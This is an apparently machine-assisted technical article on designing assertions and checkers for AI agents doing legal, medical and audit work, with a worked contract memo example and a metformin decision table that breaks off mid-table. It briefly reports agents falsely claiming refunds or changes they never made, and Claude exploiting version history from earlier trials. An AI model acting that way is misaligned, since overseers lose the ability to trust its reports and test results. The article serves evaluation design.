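# Writing checkable assertions for legal, medical and audit work done by AI agents

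## Assertions, checkers and measures of agreement

In software testing, an assertion is a statement that a check can mark as met or not met. Developers now write assertions for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, such as opening files, querying databases and changing records. Some agents do professional work, such as drafting legal memos, summarizing patient records or preparing audit reports. This work is hard to test because it has no single right answer.

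A services contract might require the customer to pay each invoice within 45 days of receiving it, and allow the supplier to suspend the service if the customer pays late, unless the two sides are in dispute. One competent lawyer might begin a memo on these payment terms with the deadline, and another with the risk of suspension. Both memos can be sound and have almost no sentences in common, so a test that compares them with a model answer will mostly measure phrasing.

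Researchers nonetheless scored generated legal text that way for years, usually with ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found ROUGE in about 95% of the papers that proposed a summarization method, and warned that such measures can penalize a paraphrase unfairly. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), compared BLEU and ROUGE with lawyers' scores for answers about contracts. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together.

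Overlap does better in some settings. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports a correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and human reviewers' grades for 45 solutions. Because the reviewers graded against a reference solution, some correlation is unsurprising. Even a good correlation gives a developer little information about what to fix. Removing the word "not" from a sentence about termination reverses the advice but barely changes the overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) accordingly reports overlap scores for its 737 free-text answers only as signs of resemblance to the reference, not of legal validity.

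Enguehard's team interviewed four lawyers and found that they typically review an answer by splitting it into separate statements, checking each against the contract, and then looking for what is missing. The team then had two lawyers review 150 answers in two ways. The lawyers agreed on correctness 77% of the time when they scored whole answers on a five-point scale, and 88% of the time when they marked statements that software had already separated. Agreement on relevance only rose from 53% to 54%. The team's members work at Robin AI, which sells legal software, and at Amazon, and the two methods also used different scales, which may explain some of the gain on correctness. The result for relevance is easier to believe, because separating the statements does not settle which of them a client needed.

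### What a trial leaves behind

Most of the vocabulary used here comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide published in January 2026. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, such as summarizing the payment terms of a supplied contract. A trial is one attempt at the task, and developers run several because results vary. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. The outcome is the state of files, databases or accounts when the trial ends. A checker, which the guide calls a grader, is the code, language model, person or panel that decides whether an assertion is true.

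Once an agent can act, its transcript may not match the outcome. A checker for the assertion "the agent issued the refund" therefore needs to look at the refund records rather than the agent's reply. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a refund of $686, when the database held no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 trials of customer-service tasks, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent's closing message claimed a success that had not happened, so a checker that relied on the message would have passed them. Another 361 closing messages were too ambiguous to classify.

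An assertion that checks the database also has to name the right record. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for agents that talk with customers by voice, includes a trial in which the agent changed the address in a customer's profile and then claimed to have changed the shipping address on the customer's orders. A check that some address had changed would have passed. The benchmark's check compared the final database with the expected one, order by order, and found one of the four required changes.

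Assertions can also check for changes that nobody requested. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business workflows, such as bookings and insurance claims, in which code inspects the final records for wrong, missing and extra changes. An agent that refunds the right customer but also refunds a stranger fails. In 30 of the workflows, they also check the agent's reply, which is good evidence of what the agent told the user, such as whether it made a required disclosure.

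Each assertion should be checked where its evidence is found. In a refund task like one Anthropic sketches, the database must show a processed refund and a resolved ticket, the transcript must contain a call to the identity-verification tool, and the reply must explain the resolution clearly. A legal memo is harder to check because the memo itself is the outcome. Code can confirm that the file exists, but most of what matters is in the prose.

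### What to check and who checks it

Four ways of checking recur in this field. A deterministic check is code that compares values, searches text or queries a database, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input. A rubric lists the criteria for one task, usually with weights that turn the verdicts into a score. A judge is a language model that reads the work and decides whether it meets a criterion. An expert panel is two or more qualified professionals who rate the same work independently.

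A rubric lists what to check, but somebody or something still has to do the checking, so a rubric can't be ranked with the others by cost and trustworthiness. Suppose one line of a rubric reads "the memo states that payment is due 45 days after the customer receives the invoice". Code could search for "45 days", but it would pass a memo that counts the 45 days from the date on the invoice (a false pass) and fail a memo that spells out "forty-five" (a false fail). A judge or a lawyer could check the same criterion by reading the sentence.

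Anthropic lists rubric scoring under model-based graders, and developers often do give rubrics to model judges. But treating the rubric and the judge as one thing makes two kinds of error harder to tell apart. If a memo with a serious flaw scores 95%, either the rubric has no line for the flaw or the judge misread the line that covers it, and a better judge would fix only the second error.

### Measuring agreement between two raters

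A developer tests whether a judge can stand in for a lawyer by having both mark the same assertions and comparing their verdicts. The table shows two invented batches of 100 assertions each.

| | Mostly sound memos | Memos with many faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 90 | 46 |
| Lawyer "met", judge "not met" | 4 | 4 |
| Lawyer "not met", judge "met" | 4 | 4 |
| Both say "not met" | 2 | 46 |
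| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Raw agreement is the share of assertions on which the two verdicts match, and it is 92% in both batches. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the mostly sound memos, each rater says "met" 94 times out of 100. Two raters who gave verdicts at that rate without reading anything would both say "met" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%, so chance agreement is about 88.7%. Kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Many researchers call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

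The figure is low because the judge caught only two of the six faults the lawyer found. Raw agreement hides this because it includes 90 easy passes. A judge that marked every assertion "met" would agree with the lawyer on 94 of the 100, more than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be 0.

The same thing happens with real ratings. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports two items on which raters agreed 13 times out of 14 and 14 times out of 14, with a kappa of 0.00 for both, because nearly every score was the same. (If every score is identical the formula comes to zero divided by zero, so the 0.00 for perfect agreement is presumably a convention.)

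A low kappa of this sort does not prove that the checker is bad, because with so few failures in the batch, the estimate depends on a handful of verdicts. If the judge in the table had caught four of the six faults instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently and stays high when nearly everything passes. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa, since it changes what is being estimated. The invented batch supports this warning, since AC1 is 0.91 for the judge in the table and 0.94 for the judge that marks everything "met". For a developer who wants to catch faults, collecting more faulty memos and publishing all four counts seems wiser.

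Kappa and raw agreement also have to cover the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that people had compared. The judges matched the human preference 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap must come from the pairs that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but it estimates chance agreement at about one third, at which 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

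Krippendorff's alpha extends kappa to any number of raters and to ordered or numeric scales. Like kappa, it can drop below zero when one verdict dominates, as *Exposía* (2026) found for rare errors in student writing. The intraclass correlation suits numeric scores and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work rather than differences between raters. *Reliability of the NICMAN Scale*, a study of a quality checklist for acupuncture trials, uses a kappa for each of the checklist's 16 items and the intraclass correlation for the total score out of 33. A rubric is structured the same way, with a verdict on each item and a total score.

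Macro F1 treats one rater, usually the expert, as correct. For the verdict "not met", precision is the fraction of the judge's "not met" verdicts that the lawyer agrees with, and recall is the fraction of the lawyer's "not met" verdicts that the judge also reached. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. For the mostly sound memos, F1 is 0.96 for "met" and 0.33 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.65.

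### Agreement with whom?

"The judge is reliable" can mean that it gives the same verdict when it repeats a check, that it agrees with other checkers, that it agrees with experts, or that its verdicts accurately reflect the quality of the work. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

A judge's agreement with itself is the easiest kind to get. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same pairs of answers several times, and the small model Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.992. It also favoured answers by position. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, one position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, the model's kappa was 0.29. Deterministic code always gives the same result on the same input, even if it searches for the wrong number.

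Checkers that share a weakness can agree with one another and all be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Advani asked five judge models to distinguish false claims of success from genuine ones, using several different prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification of the task. Advani measured the effect of confident closing language in three of the judges, and it made all three more likely to answer "completed", regardless of what had happened in the database.

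Internal consistency statistics measure whether the lines of a rubric tend to pass and fail together, but they can be mistaken for measures of the checker's reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed one such coefficient, KR-20, and got 0.522 on the verdicts of the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 on verdicts with no errors. The coefficient described the set of responses and gave no information about the judge's reliability.

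A judge's agreement with experts depends on which experts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies in which judges agreed with clinical or other experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same judge scored 83% when a match with any one expert counted and 51% against the majority of experts. Interpreting such figures requires knowing how well the experts agree among themselves, which better studies report. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge and the pooled verdict of five experts reached a kappa of 0.82 over 892 rubric checks, compared with 0.87 between the experts. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which tested judges of machine-written literature surveys, reports 0.65 between judge and human and 0.70 between humans. Averages like these can still hide poor agreement on a single criterion.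 *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judge models with clinicians' consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It found kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria.

A checker can often be right and still barely distinguish good work from bad. Enguehard and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf judge that rated the relevance of answers about contracts. It matched the lawyers' score 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the researchers' own method. But it gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which about half of the answers deserved. Its scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the lawyers' scores, compared with 0.35 for the researchers' method.

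How strict a measure of agreement should be depends on how the scores will be used. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, a psychology experiment, notes that kappa is stricter than necessary for comparing the average scores of two groups, where raters need only be consistent. Similarly, a judge that is uniformly too harsh can still show which of two versions of an agent writes better memos, but it cannot be relied on to decide whether a particular memo is fit to send, because it may reject one that is good enough.

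## Breaking a professional standard into assertions

A judge and a lawyer can agree on every verdict and still miss a serious fault if no assertion on their list covers it. In professional work, most of the list already exists as duties, which a developer can find in the client's instruction, a statute, a clinical guideline or an audit programme (the procedures an audit team plans to carry out). The hard part is turning these duties into statements that can each be settled with one verdict.

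An invented case shows how. A law firm's client provides software support to a haulage company under a services agreement. The client's owners plan to sell 40% of its shares to a company called Harrow on 1 March 2027. Many contracts give one side rights when the other gets a new owner, which lawyers call a change of control. The firm asks an agent for a memo on which provisions the sale would trigger. The memo must end with a table giving each provision's number, its effect on the client and any deadline. The agent receives the agreement and two amendments, which contain these terms:

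- Clause 1.1 defines a change of control as one buyer acquiring more than 50% of a party's shares. Amendment 2 lowers the figure to 30%.
- Clause 9.3 lets the customer terminate within 90 days of receiving notice of a change of control.
- Clause 9.4 lets the customer terminate immediately if the buyer is a "Competitor", meaning a business whose services are substantially similar to the customer's.
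- Clause 12.1 requires the supplier to give at least 30 days' notice before a change of control.
- Clause 15.2 forbids either party to transfer the agreement without consent.
- Schedule 4, paragraph 6 requires the supplier to refund prepaid fees if the customer terminates under clause 9.3.

### From duties to assertions

The developer collects the sources of duty before designing any tests. Similarly, under GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), US government auditors identify the accounts that matter, then the relevant provisions of laws, regulations, contracts and grant agreements, then the risks of error, and only later design tests. For the memo, the sources are the firm's instruction, the agreement with its schedule and amendments, and the law on how a share sale affects a contract.

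A team's past corrections are another source of assertions. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) noticed that developers tend to add an instruction to a prompt after seeing the model get something wrong. Their early assertion generator, *SPADE*, used GPT-4 to turn these edits into candidates, often more than 50 from a few edits. It then used a small set of graded outputs to discard candidates that were redundant or rejected too many good outputs. On nine real applications, it produced 14% fewer assertions and 21% fewer false failures than simpler methods. But edits mostly record faults that somebody has already seen, so a firm that had never tested its agent on an amended contract would get no assertion about amendments.

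Next, the developer lists each duty with its source, separating what the agent must do from what it must not do. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 79 written procedures that agents can look up while they work. Its rubrics contain 1,314 items for 177 tasks. Each item about a procedure cites a requirement in the procedure's text and an event or file that would show whether the agent met it.

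Prohibitions need their own list because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing. An empty memo, for example, gives no wrong advice. When the model Kimi K2.6 ran in the agent software Claude Code, it scored 0.46 out of 1 on prohibitions in the runs where it opened the procedure, but 0.58 across all runs. It must therefore have scored higher in the runs where it didn't open the procedure.

The developer then splits each duty into assertions that can each be settled with one verdict. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that grades business research reports, gives useful rules to the model that writes its checklists. Each question must cover one thing, and questions about a report's claims must make sense to somebody who has not read the report. The checklist should not penalize the same omission twice, once as an unmet requirement and again as a flaw.

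A standard can be split into too many assertions. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that SPADE had divided a check for required fields in medical summaries into more criteria than it needed. It is sensible to stop splitting when the resulting parts would always pass or fail together.

Finally, the developer writes a record for each assertion. The one for the notice duty might look like this:

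| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Clause 12.1 |
| Trigger | The sale counts as a change of control |
| Expected content | The last day for giving notice is 29 January 2027 |
| Where the evidence lies | The deadline column of the memo's table |
| What counts as failure | Any other date, or no date |
| Severity | Critical, because late notice would breach the agreement |
| Checker | Code |

The trigger matters because many duties apply only when certain facts hold. If they don't, the right verdict is "not applicable" rather than "met". Anthropic also advises testing cases where a behaviour should not occur. The developer could add a second task in which Harrow buys only 25% of the shares, so the sale triggers nothing. An agent that lists every clause mentioning a change of control would do well on the first task but fail the second.

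### Would two experts give the same verdict?

Under Anthropic's guide, a task is good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on it, and the same test applies to the criteria that model judges use. A developer can test each assertion this way by giving two lawyers the same few memos and asking them to mark each memo against the list of assertions without conferring.

The date in the record above might well fail. One lawyer could count back 30 days from 1 March and get 30 January. Another could exclude both the day of the notice and the day of the sale, as some legal rules require, and get 29 January. The contract is invented, so the developer can settle the answer by adding a sentence to clause 12.1 that excludes both days. With a real contract, the assertion would have to accept either date or require the memo to explain its count.

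Better arithmetic would not fix other faulty assertions, such as "the analysis is thorough". One lawyer may mark it met because the memo is long and careful, while another may mark it not met because the refund is missing. The developer presumably wants the memo to omit nothing important, so the rewrite names what it must include, such as "the table lists Schedule 4, paragraph 6". SPADE's running example, a tool that recommends movies, includes a similar repair. The developer first asks for a concise note, which is too vague to check, and later sets a limit of 100 words.

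"The memo identifies the customer's right to terminate and says how long the customer has to use it" is a double-barrelled assertion. If a memo mentions the right but gives the wrong period, the two lawyers have to guess which part should decide the verdict. Splitting the assertion in two fixes this and also shows the developer which part the memo got wrong.

The assertion "The memo recommends asking the customer to waive its right to terminate" requires advice that may be good, but the firm asked only which provisions the sale would trigger. Anthropic found the same problem in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks. Some tests required a script to be at a location that the task had never specified, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. The developer can add a request for recommendations to the task, or replace the assertion with a conditional one that catches dangerous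 advice without requiring any: "If the memo recommends next steps, none of them has the client complete the sale before giving notice."

A duty doesn't have to appear in the prompt if the agent can find it elsewhere. Han and colleagues kept their procedures out of the prompt and let agents open them. They also dropped any requirement that a strong model met without seeing the procedure, because they wanted to measure how agents used procedures. A law firm should keep such requirements, because the client needs the deadline whether or not the agent got it from the procedure.

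The list of assertions also needs testing as a whole. Anthropic suggests preparing a reference solution that satisfies every assertion, which for the memo means asking a lawyer to write one. If the lawyer can't satisfy them all, some of the assertions conflict. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic suspects that the task is flawed before it suspects the model.

### How auditors use the word

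Financial auditors use "assertion" in a related but different sense. In an audit, the company's managers make the assertions and the auditor tests them. By publishing accounts, the managers claim that the figures are right in several ways, even if they never say so. IAASB's *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised)* (2019), a draft of an international auditing standard, defines assertions as representations, "explicit or otherwise".

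A memo makes unspoken claims too. By listing three clauses, it implies that the clauses exist and that there is no fourth. The five categories in PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for auditors of US public companies, therefore carry over well:

| Category | What managers claim about the accounts | What a memo claims about the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The assets exist and the transactions took place | The clauses exist and the sale would trigger them |
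| Completeness | Nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing | No clause that the sale would trigger is missing |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are appropriate | The dates, periods and sums are right |
| Rights and obligations | The company has rights to the assets and owes the debts | Each right or duty belongs to the party named |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify, describe and disclose items properly | The memo describes each effect fairly and discloses doubts |

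Existence and completeness require searches in opposite directions. An auditor tests whether recorded stock exists by picking items from the records and looking for them in the warehouse. To test whether the records are complete, the auditor picks items in the warehouse and looks for them in the records. For the memo, a reviewer checks existence by taking each clause it cites and looking for it in the agreement. To check completeness, the reviewer reads the agreement and looks for each relevant clause in the memo.

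A developer who makes only the first kind of check will pass a memo that omits the refund. The refund is easy to miss because Schedule 4 refers to clause 9.3 without mentioning a change of control, so a keyword search would miss it. Completeness checks also take more work to prepare, since somebody has to read all the sources and write down what a correct memo would include.

Evidence that supports one category of assertion may not support another. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish audit regulator's standard on evidence, notes that a share certificate or similar document may show that an asset exists without showing who owns it or what it is worth. Likewise, an accurate quotation shows that a clause exists but not that the memo interprets it correctly. PCAOB also warns that asking a company's staff does not provide sufficient evidence on its own,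 which is a good reason not to accept an agent's word that it read both amendments.

The PCAOB lets auditors use different categories if they can still identify the kinds of error that might occur. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, includes "cut-off", which means that the accounts record each transaction in the right period. The equivalent for a contract is to use the version in force on the relevant date. A memo that overlooked Amendment 2 would apply the original threshold of 50%, conclude that Harrow's purchase of 40% triggers none of the change-of-control clauses, and get nearly everything wrong.

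### The memo in twelve assertions

| | Assertion | Category | Severity | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every clause the memo cites exists in the agreement or its amendments | Existence | Serious | Code |
| 2 | Every quotation matches the cited text word for word | Existence | Serious | Code |
| 3 | The table lists clause 9.3 (termination) | Completeness | Critical | Code |
| 4 | The table lists clause 12.1 (notice) | Completeness | Critical | Code |
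| 5 | The table lists Schedule 4, paragraph 6 (refund) | Completeness | Serious | Code |
| 6 | The table does not list clause 15.2 (transfer) | Occurrence | Serious | Code |
| 7 | The table gives 29 January 2027 as the last day for notice | Valuation | Critical | Code |
| 8 | The memo applies the 30% threshold from Amendment 2 | Cut-off | Critical | Judge |
| 9 | The memo says the customer has 90 days from receiving notice to terminate | Valuation | Serious | Judge |
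| 10 | The memo says the client would owe the refund to the customer | Rights and obligations | Serious | Judge |
| 11 | The memo says the customer could terminate immediately if Harrow is a Competitor | Disclosure | Critical | Judge |
| 12 | The memo's view on whether Harrow is a Competitor is one that a careful lawyer could defend | Judgment | Critical | Expert panel |

Code can check seven of these assertions, mostly because the task asks for a table with clause numbers and dates. If the memo were continuous prose, most of them would need a judge. Even with a table, code that finds "9.3" in the first column does not check what the memo says about that clause. A memo could list the clause and wrongly claim that it entitles the customer to a discount. Assertion 9 is meant to catch that sort of misreading.

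Assertion 6 is included because people often confuse a sale of the supplier's shares with a transfer of the agreement. A share sale changes who owns the supplier, but the supplier remains the party to the agreement. The clause on transfers would therefore apply only if its wording extended to share sales, which it does not.

Some assertions depend on others. If the memo never mentions the refund, it fails assertion 5, and assertion 10 should then be marked "not applicable" so that the memo doesn't lose credit twice for one omission.

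Assertion 12 fails the two-expert test, and rewriting it can only partly fix that. Suppose Harrow sells route-planning software to hauliers, and the customer has begun to sell its own. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether the two companies' services are substantially similar. They would agree that the memo must raise the question, so the developer can make that a separate assertion (assertion 11). Because the answer is open to dispute, the code should neither require nor forbid a table row for clause 9.4. The quality of the memo's answer remains a matter of judgment, but the developer should keep assertion 12 because whether the customer can leave immediately may be what the client most needs to know.

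The answer key can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. If an agent lists a clause that is not in the key, sending the memo to a lawyer seems safer than failing it automatically, because the lawyer who wrote the key may have missed that clause.

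### Claims that nobody expected

A list written in advance can't cover every claim a memo might make. Suppose the memo says that Harrow already owns a haulage company and concludes that Harrow is a Competitor. None of the first eleven assertions tests whether Harrow owns one, and the panel may accept the claim without checking it.

JADE, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds checks on such claims. Lin and colleagues at Alibaba built it for questions about sourcing products, such as where to find certified suppliers. Experts first wrote 17 templates that describe what a good answer needs, which took them less than 15 person-days. The certification template, for example, requires an answer to acknowledge the requirements of each target market. The system selects the templates that fit a question, about five on average, and a model turns them into yes-or-no questions.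 The selection depends only on the original question, so every report that answers it is checked against the same templates.

A model then reads the report, writes 4 to 10 more questions about that report's facts and reasoning, and notes which facts each conclusion depends on. An agent checks the facts on the web, and a judge scores the reasoning. If any fact behind a conclusion scores below a set threshold, the conclusion scores zero, even if the reasoning for it is good. In the auditors' terms, the templates mainly test completeness, and the checks on the report's facts test existence.

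One report advised a seller of cashmere coats to launch a coat in "Coral Pink", because the colour company Pantone had supposedly named it Color of the Year for 2026. Pantone had chosen a white called Cloud Dancer. JADE gave the recommendation no credit, but a judge that scored the report as a whole might have praised the marketing idea.

The rule can also be too strict. For the same coats, a report converted a price of 999 to 1,199 Canadian dollars into about 730 to 875 US dollars, roughly 1.5% too high. JADE marked the conversion false and gave no credit to the dependent argument that the coats would cost far more than ordinary wool coats at $300 to $400. That argument still holds at the corrected price. Auditors try to avoid overreacting to small errors by setting materiality, the size of misstatement that would matter to a reader, when they plan the audit. A developer can likewise write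 a tolerance into the record of what counts as failure.

Lin and colleagues tested JADE on 180 reports that five experts had also graded. Its scores had a correlation of 0.858 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.667 for a judge that gave one overall score. A model-written checklist without the expert templates reached 0.769. Adding the templates raised this to 0.844, which accounts for most of JADE's gain over the plain checklist.

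Checking each report's own claims added only 0.014 to the correlation with experts, and the web checks roughly doubled the cost, from 6 to 13 cents per report. But correlation with experts may understate the value of these checks. According to the paper, the currency error would look plausible to a human reviewer, and catching errors that experts missed can't improve a system's agreement with them.

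The results in medicine are much weaker. On 474 questions from HealthBench, for which physicians had written checklists, JADE's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the scores from those checklists. A model had written the templates for this test by summarizing the physicians' checklists, which may have lowered the correlation. The paper reports 0.53 after removing about a fifth of the questions, but it removed those on which the two scores differed most, so the correlation was almost certain to rise. Many of the removed questions depended on exact doses or guideline grades. A clinician would most want those details checked, so general templates don't replace assertions drawn from the guideline for the case at hand.

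### Lists that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* came a few months after SPADE and introduced EvalGen, a tool that lets users choose the criteria and then uses their grades to select an implementation of each one. On product descriptions, four assertions from EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine from SPADE caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of 84 calls between doctors and patients, EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE five, but both caught only a third of the bad summaries.

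Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to check a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but they discovered some of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some practitioners wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two practitioners first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

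Practitioners could also agree on the wording of a criterion but disagree about which outputs met it. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output. One was happy for the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike", but another did not want it to extract Nike at all. Both received the same code, which searched for the hash character and so suited only the first. The two-expert test has to use real outputs because these two would probably have agreed on the written criterion.

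The paper concludes that nobody can set all the criteria before grading begins. Nine people who spent up to 40 minutes on a task about tweets are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they had no professional standard to start from. The customer's 90 days in clause 9.3 do not depend on what agents write. The first batch of memos will probably still reveal a duty that the developer overlooked. Adding that duty corrects the list, but relaxing "every quotation matches" to "most quotations match" because agents rarely get them all right would lower the standard.

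A developer can tell whether a proposed change to an assertion is justified by asking for its source. This is easier if the list of assertions was complete before anyone saw an output. If the agreement, the instruction or the law supports the change, the developer makes it and marks the earlier memos again. If the only support is what agents usually produce, the assertion should stay as it was.

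## Checks that code can decide, including branch checks

Code can decide seven of the twelve assertions about the Harrow memo, and similar checks work for medical and audit documents. Each check applies a rule to an input and fails if the input breaks the rule. The examples in this table are invented.

| Check | Input | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | The memo's table | Every row has a clause number, an effect and either a deadline or "none" | The deadline for clause 9.3 is blank |
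| Recomputed total | An audit workpaper and the sales ledger | The sampled invoices add up to the stated total | The agent left out a credit note |
| Quotation match | The memo and the agreement | Each quotation appears word for word in the clause cited | The memo drops "not" from a quotation |
| Citation lookup | A reference list and a library catalogue | The catalogue has an entry with the same author, title and year | The catalogue has no such book |
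| End state | The refund records before and after the run | The requested refund is the only change | A second customer also got a refund |
| Tool calls | The transcript | The agent verified the customer's identity before paying a refund | The agent paid first |

A check on required fields is the easiest to write and proves the least. For example, it can show that a deadline column contains a date, but not that the date is right. Developers should still run it early, because other checks depend on those fields.

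Recomputing a figure is a stronger check when the code reads its inputs from the source records. Suppose an agent tests 40 invoices worth $120,000, finds that the company overstated them by $2,400, and projects the same 2% error onto annual sales of $3 million. Code can confirm the total, the 2% error rate and the projected error of $60,000. It should take the 40 amounts from the company's ledger, because a table with a wrongly copied amount can still add up. An auditor has to decide whether an error of $60,000 is material.

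Before code compares a quotation with its source, it should remove formatting differences. A PDF may split a word at the end of a line, for example, or use curly quotation marks where the memo has straight ones. An exact match can still mislead, because the check would pass a memo that accurately quotes the outdated 50% threshold from clause 1.1 or ends a quotation just before the word "unless".

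Code can check the end state of a database by comparing the records before and after the run. Each run has to start from a clean copy because leftovers from earlier runs can affect the result. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history from previous trials.

Checks on tool calls look for required or forbidden actions in the transcript. Anthropic's example refund test requires a call to the refund tool with an amount of no more than 100. Prohibitions are harder to check. Code that looks for calls to a "delete" tool will pass an agent that deleted the record with a database command instead, so the developer should also check that the record is still there.

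Anthropic warns against testing for an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the developer did not expect. An assertion about order makes sense when the order is required. For example, an agent must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, but it can read the refund policy before or after the identity check.

### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

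Citation errors can cost money even when the conclusions survive. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system behind the country's automated welfare penalties. The report cost $290,000, according to Paoli (2025), and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the money after readers found errors. The department had asked for the last instalment of A$97,587 back, warning that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis, and has since released its correspondence with the firm (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). Deloitte corrected the report and stood by its findings.

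In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a court case summary. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Paoli also mentions a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, and Information Age's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors* mentions a judge's misspelled name.

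| Error in the report | Would a lookup have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist | Yes, in a library catalogue |
| An article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist | Yes, if the code looks for the title and not just the journal and year |
| A real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title | Yes, if the title has to match |
| The same article, cited for a point it does not make | No |
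| Mistakes in the summary of a real court case | No, because the case exists |
| A fabricated quotation from a judgment | No, but a quotation match would have |
| A judge's misspelled name | Yes, in the court's list of judges |

A journalist had asked Deloitte about the four academic works in the table. A lookup by author and title would have flagged all four, but a looser lookup by author, journal and issue would have found Carney's article and passed the citation.

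Deloitte cited the article, under the wrong title, to support a recommendation about modular system design. According to the journalist, the article argues against attaching excessive conditions to welfare payments. With the right title, the citation would have passed any lookup and still failed to support the recommendation. Code can place a claim next to the cited passage, but a person or a model has to read both and decide whether the passage supports the claim.

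Deloitte's staff had given the AI tool their complete list of sources along with the draft citations. If that list was accurate, code could also have compared the finished citations with it, without needing a catalogue, and flagged every work the tool had invented.

### Turning a rule into a decision table

Many professional rules require different actions depending on the facts. A branch check tests whether the agent took the action the rule requires for the facts of the case. This differs from branch coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests run. To write branch checks, a developer first turns the rule into a decision table with one row for each outcome.

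For example, metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, can increase the risk of a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood in patients whose kidneys work poorly. Doctors measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), where a lower number means worse function. Under the current US label, Cardinal Health's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2025), patients with an eGFR below 30 must not take the drug, and starting it is not recommended between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes metformin and their eGFR falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.

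The US drug regulator set these thresholds in a safety notice, FDA (2016), which also asks for an eGFR test at least once a year. Suppose an agent reads patients' records and drafts recommendations for a doctor to approve. Its decision table might look like this:

| Patient | eGFR | Recommendation | Duty it triggers | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | No result | Test before deciding | Request an eGFR test | No result |
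| New | Below 30 | Do not start | Warn the doctor that the patient must not take it | 29 |
| New | 30 to 45 | Starting is not recommended | Give the eGFR as the reason | 30 and 45 |
| New | Above 45 | Kidney function allows starting | Schedule a test within a year | 46 |
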